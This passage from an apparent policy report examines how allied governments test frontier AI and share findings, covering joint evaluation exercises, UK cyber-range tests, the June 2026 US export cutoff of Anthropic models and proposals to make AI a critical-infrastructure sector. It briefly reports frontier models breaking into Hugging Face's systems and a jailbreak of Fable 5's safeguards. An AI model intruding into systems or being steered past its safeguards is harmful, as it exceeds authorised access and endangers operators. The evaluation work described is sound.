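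Ireland also shows how unevenly EU laws are implemented. It was among the first countries to notify the Commission of its contact point for the AI Act, but at the time of the assessment it had not yet written NIS2 into national law. The agency recommended a voluntary security framework in the meantime and expected certification to be available in 2027. By the end of 2027, operators of high-risk AI will have to notify vendors of serious incidents, and the Commission's draft would require them to do so within 24 hours of identifying one. An organisation that does not monitor its AI, or does not know which tools its staff are using, may never identify an incident, so the 24-hour period would not begin.

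## Joint guidance and joint testing by allied agencies

Each EU country will handle its own reports of AI incidents, and the United States and the United Kingdom use their own methods to assess AI risks. Since 2022 allied agencies have also worked together, issuing joint advice to infrastructure operators and running the same tests on the same AI models. They learned a good deal from the tests about why two laboratories can get different scores.

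### The EU-US roadmap

The United States and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy. In its *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), officials agreed to bring their approaches to AI risk closer together without trying to write a common law. The EU was drafting the AI Act while the United States relied mostly on voluntary frameworks, and both remained free to regulate as they liked.

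Officials planned to agree on the meaning of words such as "risk", "harm" and "risk threshold", and to build a public online hub of methods for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is. They also planned compatible tests and a tracker of existing and emerging risks, which would draw on AI incident data. Three expert groups were to do the work. Officials sorted the objectives into short-term and long-term but gave none a date.

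The tracker was the most promising idea for infrastructure because it could have supplied some of the historical data that CISA officials later said they lacked. If the two sides had started recording incidents in early 2023, they would now have almost four years of records that use the same terms.

The experts published a glossary of 65 terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024, but there is no public sign of the tracker or the hub. When officials presented the roadmap to companies and campaigners in May 2023, they had already postponed the hub to "the longer term", according to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023). They also stressed that both sides kept full autonomy and that the council would not produce standards.

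Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, called the EU-US Trade and Technology Council an important platform but warned that its non-binding nature limited its impact. Its non-binding nature also made it easy to abandon. Ministers last met in April 2024, and the council lapsed after Trump returned to office. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the Trump administration's international work on AI has focused mainly on exports, and it prefers agreements with individual countries such as India and Japan.

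### Advice for infrastructure operators

Cybersecurity agencies have kept working together through the change of government in Washington. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The American agencies were CISA, the FBI and the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA). The others were the national cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

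Much of the danger that CISA and its partners describe involves no attacker, which is unusual for guidance from cybersecurity agencies. They warn that a model of an industrial process can drift, meaning it becomes less accurate over time. For example, a model trained on data from a pumping station with new pumps may misread the station once the pumps are worn. The agencies also warn that AI can lead people or machines to bypass safety processes.

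CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) summarises the four principles that organise the advice. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI and teach their staff about them. Before buying a tool, they should ask whether they need AI for the job and what the vendor will do with their data. They should then make somebody responsible for the system, test it continuously, ensure that people can oversee it, and include it in their incident response plans.

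The nine agencies let each operator choose its own tests for continuous testing and decide how much drift is too much. Operators do not have to report the results, so the agencies might never learn that one vendor's model was failing at many companies.

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents, NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Germany and the Netherlands, which had signed the December guidance, did not sign it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agents as relying on large language models to reason, plan, make decisions and act autonomously.

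The agencies were concerned about both attacks on agents and the agents' own behaviour. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* lists risks including weaknesses that agents inherit from their language models, more points of entry for attackers, and reduced accountability. If an agent changes a setting at a power company after reading an email, it may be hard to tell whether the email's author, the vendor or the employee who switched on the agent is responsible.

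The agencies advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and build in security controls from the beginning. A water company might first let an agent draft maintenance orders for an engineer to approve, and only much later consider letting it schedule repairs. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish, a company that sells AI agents, interprets this in *Five Eyes to Enterprises* as an instruction to design for recovery because nobody can yet certify that an agent is safe.

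That advice looked wise within three months, when the break-ins by frontier models came to light. But it is meant for organisations that adopt agents. Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI models that got into its systems, so careful adoption could not have protected it. The guidance sets up no channel for a company in that position to warn others, and it does not ask adopters to report an agent's misbehaviour to the six agencies.

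### One model in three laboratories

Ten governments have given a network of national institutes the job of improving AI evaluation methods. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology department, DSIT. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

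In the network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model to find out whether they would get the same results. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. One benchmark consists of primary-school maths problems. Another tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents something. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that these tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

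| Institute | Maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines two things: how much of the model's answer is right, and how much of the right answer it includes.

On the maths problems, all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans had even used the same examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read through the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that is cut off before it finishes reasoning gets no credit. After the teams fixed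 this, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. Britain's was still 1.6 points below the American score, slightly more than the margins of error would explain.

The three countries got different reading comprehension scores because they prompted the model differently. None of them had made a mistake, so debugging could not remove the gap. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and the Singaporeans gave basic instructions, the British with no examples and the Singaporeans with four. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one. If a law had restricted models that scored above 80, the United States would have restricted this model and its two partners would not have.

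A score therefore reflects how hard the testers tried as well as what the model can do. This matters more for dangerous abilities than for reading comprehension, because a low score on a hacking test may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers gave up sooner than a determined attacker would. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to perform at its best "capability elicitation."

The exercise succeeded in one respect, since the institutes found why their scores differed and published the embarrassing first numbers. It also showed that agreement takes a lot of work, because three well-funded laboratories needed weekly meetings and access to each other's code to agree on a score for school maths.

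### Testing agents across borders

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was much larger, dealt with agents and had two parts. In the cybersecurity part, Australia, the EU's AI Office and the United Kingdom tested two models on public collections of hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they first agreed on identical settings. Each agent had ten tries at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per try. Each institute then changed different settings to see how the results changed.

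Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. Increasing the randomness of the models' answers made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. On between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into software faults in the simulated computers. Those tasks could still be solved by other routes, but the faults may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

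Singapore led the other part, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. One model behaved safely in about 57% of cases in its best language, and the other in about 35%. The best pass rates were around 99% in an earlier exercise that only involved conversation, but the comparison is rough because the models and topics were different.

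The institutes also used two other AI models to judge whether each agent had behaved safely, and had people check the verdicts. One judge disagreed with the people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. Human checking in nine languages is expensive, so evaluators have a strong incentive to rely on such judges. If two governments used different judges, they could easily reach different conclusions about the same behavior.

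The network published the full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), in January 2026. It lists representatives of nine members, all except the United States. The models appear only as letters, from A to F. Hiding the names was reasonable in a study of methods and probably kept developers from treating the exercise as a ranking, but it also means that a utility or a minister cannot use the results to decide which model to buy or restrict.

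Not every participant learned to run such tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied the documented roles of all ten members in the network's three published exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part does not give an institute the authority or equipment to test independently. They are mainly concerned with poorer countries, but their conclusion applies to any ally that wants to check a partner's finding itself.

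In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, written for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings and scoring rules to keep the same, how to elicit a model's abilities, and what to log. These topics largely match the lessons of the Llama exercise twenty months earlier. The institutes now plan to work on best practice for testing agents.

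### NATO

NATO has done little in public to treat AI as a danger to infrastructure. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), its leaders presented AI as something that makes the alliance stronger, writing that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". They also promised to keep adapting to "hybrid threats and recurrent shocks", the kind of language that covers sabotage and cyberattacks, but did not mention AI in that passage.

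Allies discussed hostile uses of AI, including disinformation, when they revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024. NATO's seven baseline requirements for civil resilience, in place since 2016, could also cover AI failures. They include reliable supplies of energy, food and water, and working communications and transport, so a blackout caused by a faulty AI tool would fall under the energy requirement. But each member is responsible for its own resilience, and NATO does not publish how well each one meets the requirements, so citizens cannot tell whether military planners have considered such a blackout.

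The alliance is well placed to notice when several members depend on the same model for logistics or intelligence, whereas no member's own risk assessment would cover the others' systems.

### Why advice is easier to share than findings

Allies have published at least one joint finding about a named model. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor another Chinese model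 achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

This is more useful to a hospital's security manager than anything in the 2025 exercise, because it names a product and describes what it can do to a network like the hospital's. But the circumstances were favourable. Only two governments had to agree, and neither was criticising one of its own companies or depending on one for access, because the developer, Moonshot, was Chinese, had already released the model and planned to publish its weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy.

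Britain tests American models under voluntary agreements. In September its institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute has since received newer models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the risk of losing access gives it a reason to be tactful. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* sets out ways to give outside evaluators secure access, which would help with the risk of theft but not with the institute's dependence on companies for access.

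A related problem is that secrecy will make it hardest for allies to check each other's results on the abilities that worry them most. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about biological weapons or hacking. That is sensible, since the questions could help an attacker and a developer could train its model to pass them. But the institutes found the errors in the Llama exercise because they shared everything.

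Advice avoids nearly all of these problems. An agency can tell operators to make an agent's actions reversible without having tested any agent, and the recommendation is sound whether the chance of serious misbehaviour is 1% or 20%. Companies are unlikely to object to it, and governments don't have to act on it. A finding, however, must include a number, and the Llama exercise showed that careful people can honestly arrive at different ones, in that case 73 and 83. A government that signs a finding also has to explain what it will do about the model.

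Advice alone cannot show whether the money an operator spends on maintaining manual controls and practising with them is well spent, as with the water company's chlorine backup. Still, "start small and keep a way back" may be enough for a company deciding whether to let an agent near its control systems.

Allies could probably produce more shared findings most easily by testing models with downloadable weights. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that in April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Giambertoni's RAND study, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (2026), considers European doubts about relying on the United States a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. Britain and these partners could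 all run the same downloadable model without permission from Washington or a developer, and could repeat each other's tests. Such models trail the best American ones, but criminals can download them too, and no government can recall them.

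## US control over the release of frontier models, and what it means for allies

Britain depends on American developers' cooperation to test their strongest models, and in June 2026 allies learned that this cooperation might not be enough. The US government used export controls to cut off every foreigner, including citizens of its closest allies, from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for all its customers. Access returned after 19 days. The cutoff, though imposed by an ally, illustrated a 2024 warning from the Dutch intelligence agencies that dependence on foreign suppliers, and on the states behind them, could become dangerous.

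### How Britain tests a model

The AI Security Institute can test a model but does not decide whether it goes on sale. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government thought current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. Narayan, the AI minister, did not say, but replied that the institute existed to deepen understanding of the risks, work with the national security community and help companies manage the dangers, according to Parallel Parliament.

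The institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, illustrate its methods. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic gave the institute early access, and the institute could compare the model with earlier ones because it has run cyber tests since 2023. Some of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens per run on these tasks, twenty times the limit in the allies' joint exercise of July 2025.

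Single tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. The testers estimate that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can make five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody notices the failures.

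The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The model also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates operational technology. This was only limited reassurance, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the industrial part. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference between the two ranges could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result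 matters more to a water company because no model had finished that range before, and an April assessment that AI could not do so would have been out of date within weeks.

### Who tests models in the United States

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has been the government's main body for testing models before release and publishing the results, and it has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. Companies take part voluntarily. Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government until Trump revoked it (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*).

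In April the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after a few days in the job. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

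The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gives the central judgement to the director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. Officials had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them, and can help the government choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

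Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the threshold has to be secret. Outsiders can discount the British result because they know the range had no defenders, but they cannot assess the NSA's verdict in the same way. An ally that disagrees with the verdict will not know whether the disagreement is about the model or the method. The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never reach the threshold.

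CAISI has resumed publishing since the halt, at least on foreign models. In July it published its joint assessment with the British institute of China's Kimi K3.

### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic suggested?

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it limited access to a group of partners who could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The decision drew attention to both the danger and Anthropic, and some people dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, considered the question unsettled because the British institute could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

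The sceptics were right about what the April tests left open. The May results weakened their position but did not settle the matter, because the test ranges still had no defenders. A small utility with unpatched servers already had reason to worry in April, but the published evidence was inconclusive for a large bank.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted version, but has extra safeguards against uses such as hacking. After that, the dispute was mostly about whether those safeguards worked.

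### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the Mythos or Fable models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the requirement covered people from allied countries. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

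According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* traces the report to researchers at Amazon. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also said that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the British institute and others had found no method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

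Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but some independent experts also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers. Alex Stamos organised an open letter from cybersecurity leaders urging the government to reverse its decision, according to Tech Policy Press's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*.

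The size of the threat depends on how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, withdrawing Fable took a tool away from defenders and barely hindered attackers. If the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, stopping it quickly was sensible. The government may have had evidence that Anthropic had not seen, but it did not publish any. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the letter either.

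The legal basis was also new. Export controls usually apply to goods, software and technical information that leave the country, but Fable stayed on Anthropic's servers while customers sent it questions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over such use. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the fear that such services would use Fable had a factual basis, but it knew of no precedent for extending the rule to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

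### What allies could see and use

The government loosened the restrictions on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approval covered a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners after the government asked it not to launch more widely.

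| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–25 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26–30 June | Approved US organisations | No customers | Small group of partners |
| From 1 July | No export licence needed | No export licence needed | Small group of partners, until the government cleared a wide launch, reported on 8 July |

Lutnick withdrew the June controls after his department evaluated "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not say how the risks had changed in less than three weeks, so a company deciding whether to rely on Fable again could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the government had changed its mind.

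During those 19 days, allied governments knew little more than what newspapers had reported. The British institute knew more because it had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff still needed a licence because the requirement covered foreigners everywhere.

Operators in allied countries could still use Anthropic's older models, and nothing suggests that any essential service failed. They lost the newest tools for finding flaws in their own systems, and American operators lost them too, until 26 June. European organisations had particular reason to be annoyed, because they were shut out again ten days after Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June. The announcement was partly meant to make amends with them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

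The problem for allies was clearest in the five days after 26 June, when an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses but a Danish one could not. The executive order could create a similar gap over the longer term, because it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities in the United States obtain covered models where appropriate, but makes no such provision for their counterparts abroad.

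Allies would still get some of the benefit. If an American utility finds a flaw in a widely used program, the vendor's patch protects the Danish company as well, and the order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate such repairs. But a patch will not fix a badly configured firewall in Aarhus or a control program that a local contractor wrote fifteen years ago. The Danish company needs the model to find those weaknesses, and may not get it until the day criminals do.

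### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework around the start of August and told a handful of companies at a meeting that they would not publish it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms not at the meeting might not volunteer for a process they knew too little about. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or disclose which companies had taken part.

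Several analysts concluded that the government had created a licensing system without admitting it. Washington's think tanks usually divide over deregulation, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed on this point. In the latter, Adam Conner argued that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. OpenAI was hardly free to refuse a request to delay its own products after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's. It may have had other reasons to agree, but when the government clears a launch, as it did for GPT-5.6, the effect is much the same as granting a licence.

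In the autumn, outsiders still did not know whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments, the question that matters most to allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, listed this among the unknowns, along with which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, from Britain's AI testing institute, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By 25 September, both OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to withhold their next models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses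 ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If so, the companies were probably not acting entirely on their own in September.

Attempts to see the framework have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group two months earlier, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. An allied government might see more in private, but its country's hospitals and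 power companies would not.

### One supplier, several verdicts

American authorities have also disagreed about Anthropic itself. The company had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that would more naturally apply to a supplier the government feared an enemy might control. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability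 to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Meanwhile the Commerce Department had treated the same company's models as too powerful for foreigners and then cleared them, and Britain's institute kept working with the company. These verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, because the Pentagon was worried that a supplier might limit how soldiers use a product, while Commerce was worried about who else might use it. But a British water company that sees "supply-chain risk" in a news story could easily think that Claude is insecure, which is not what the Pentagon's dispute was about. The utility would need to know the reason for the designation and whether the same problem could affect a water company.

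### The security case and the allied objection

The case for American control starts with allies' own evidence. British tests suggest that frontier models can take over weakly defended networks, an ability that a determined foreign intelligence service would want to use. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Control is also still practical for closed models. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software, but closed models run in their developers' data centres, and developers can cut off users, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out. Delaying a release gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. Anthropic objected to the June order but said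 that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Allies can accept nearly all of this and still object that the June order restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to danger. It shut out a Dutch hospital on the same terms as a Russian spy. A blanket ban may be justified for a few days while officials find out what has gone wrong. But after two weeks the government was able to write exemptions for selected American organisations and their foreign employees, so it could presumably have written some for allied organisations.

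Two months before the order, Calcara and Meyers (2026) described the policy habits behind it in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the think tanks CERRE and the Atlantic Council that is mostly about chips. They argue that American export policy has three conflicting aims: keeping technology from rivals, protecting American industry and winning concessions in trade talks. In 2025 the administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them, reportedly in return for 15% of the revenue. European leaders fear that any rule affecting them could change in the next deal with Beijing.

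Calcara and Meyers also criticise the administration for treating allies as "export destinations" rather than as partners with interests of their own. They say the problem predates Trump. Biden's rule on chip exports put Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states under stricter licensing than other EU members, despite their strong support for American security policy. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025, saying it had stifled American innovation, without mentioning the harm to relations with Europe.

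The June episode supports their complaint about unpredictability, with a ban, an exemption and a withdrawal in under three weeks. It fits the "export destinations" charge less well, because a government interested only in selling to allies would not have cut off a product with customers all over the world. Security officials prevailed over commercial interests, and allies still lost out. Under both kinds of policy, Washington decided without its allies. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France the following week, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

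Europe contributes to the problem. Calcara and Meyers note that EU members disagree about how much of a threat China poses, and that some guard their control over export policy against the Commission. American officials can reasonably ask whether a model shared with 27 governments would stay out of the wrong hands. The paper suggests regular talks to avoid surprises, along with joint scenario planning and risk assessment. A joint exercise in which Washington withdraws a model at short notice would take few resources, and officials on both sides would at least learn which hospitals and grid operators needed an exemption.

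Governments have mostly responded by trying to depend less on the United States. Germany decided in June to set up its own AI security institute, which will focus mainly on how advanced models affect cybersecurity, according to the research group LawAI. A group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The EU has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen its own infrastructure. But the German institute will still need access to American models to test them. Calcara and Meyers also expect the AI "gigafactories" the Commission supports to rely heavily on American-designed chips, which Washington also controls.

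## The proposal to make AI a critical-infrastructure sector

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force a frontier model offline, but no federal agency has the specific job of keeping AI services running. Two organisations proposed ways to fill that gap. In June, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) asked the president to add AI data centres to the official list of critical-infrastructure sectors. In August, *The Invisible Backbone*, from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for a sector that covers the whole AI industry.

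### What designation does

Under a 2001 law, critical infrastructure means systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition applies to particular systems, so a data centre can meet it today. A sector is an administrative grouping, and presidents have set the list of 16 sectors by directive. The U.S. Code requires the government to publish any designation in the Federal Register, its official journal.

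Each sector has a lead agency. According to a Department of Homeland Security (2021) review ordered by Congress, these agencies rank their sectors' risks, pass threat information between companies and government, help respond to incidents and contribute to emergency plans. Companies also get federal help, often free, including incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

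Companies mostly choose whether to take part. HSToday reported that officials at lead agencies named this as one of their two main difficulties, along with having little or no money set aside for the work. Incident reporting is the main exception. A 2022 law requires CISA to make infrastructure companies report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, although in June 2026 the American Security Project still described the detailed rules as forthcoming.

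An industry can get some of these benefits without designation. Space is not a designated sector, but the space industry has had a centre for sharing threat information since 2019. Its chair, Visner (2026), told a House subcommittee in April that it has more than 120 members and a watch centre in Colorado. As of February, CISA was planning a similar centre for AI, according to CyberScoop.

### Is AI one sector?

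In the 2021 review, CISA proposed five questions for judging a possible new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses them into four criteria. These are that the sector is a coherent set of assets that serves a common function, that its disruption could be debilitating, that existing arrangements do not fully manage its risks, and that its members would benefit from working together. CISA described the process as a deliberation that might produce several options, although it said five positive answers should lead to a recommendation.

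Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI. The definition includes model developers, data centres, makers of specialised chips and platforms that deliver models to customers. It also covers the communications links between AI data centres and the power plants on their sites.

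The parts of the proposed sector depend on each other but do different things. A chip factory makes a product that customers can stockpile, while a model provider sells a service that can become unavailable within a minute. The "main purpose" test is also hard to apply to a cloud data centre that hosts both a hospital's patient records and a chatbot. Existing sectors have unclear boundaries too, so this need not rule out an AI sector, but someone would have to decide which buildings and companies belong. Americans for Responsible Innovation leaves much of that decision to a later assessment by CISA and the standards agency NIST.

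### Would losing it be debilitating?

The AI industry is highly concentrated. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had nearly 90% of the market for models that businesses build into their own software. Both estimates are about a year old, and they measure sales, which only roughly indicate how much losing a supplier would harm customers.

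Americans for Responsible Innovation relies heavily on usage figures. It cites surveys in which 51% of professional software developers used AI tools daily in 2025, and 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week in 2024. An outage would therefore inconvenience many people, but it would not necessarily be debilitating, because a programmer whose assistant is offline can still write code, only more slowly. The American Security Project gives a more relevant figure of more than 440 government uses of AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects. To judge how debilitating an outage would be in those cases, one would also need to know whether staff could make the decisions without AI, and for how long.

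The June cutoff of Anthropic's newest models caused no known failure of an essential service, but it was a mild test because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Suddenly losing every model from one provider would be a harder test, especially if its customers all switched to the same competitor and overloaded it.

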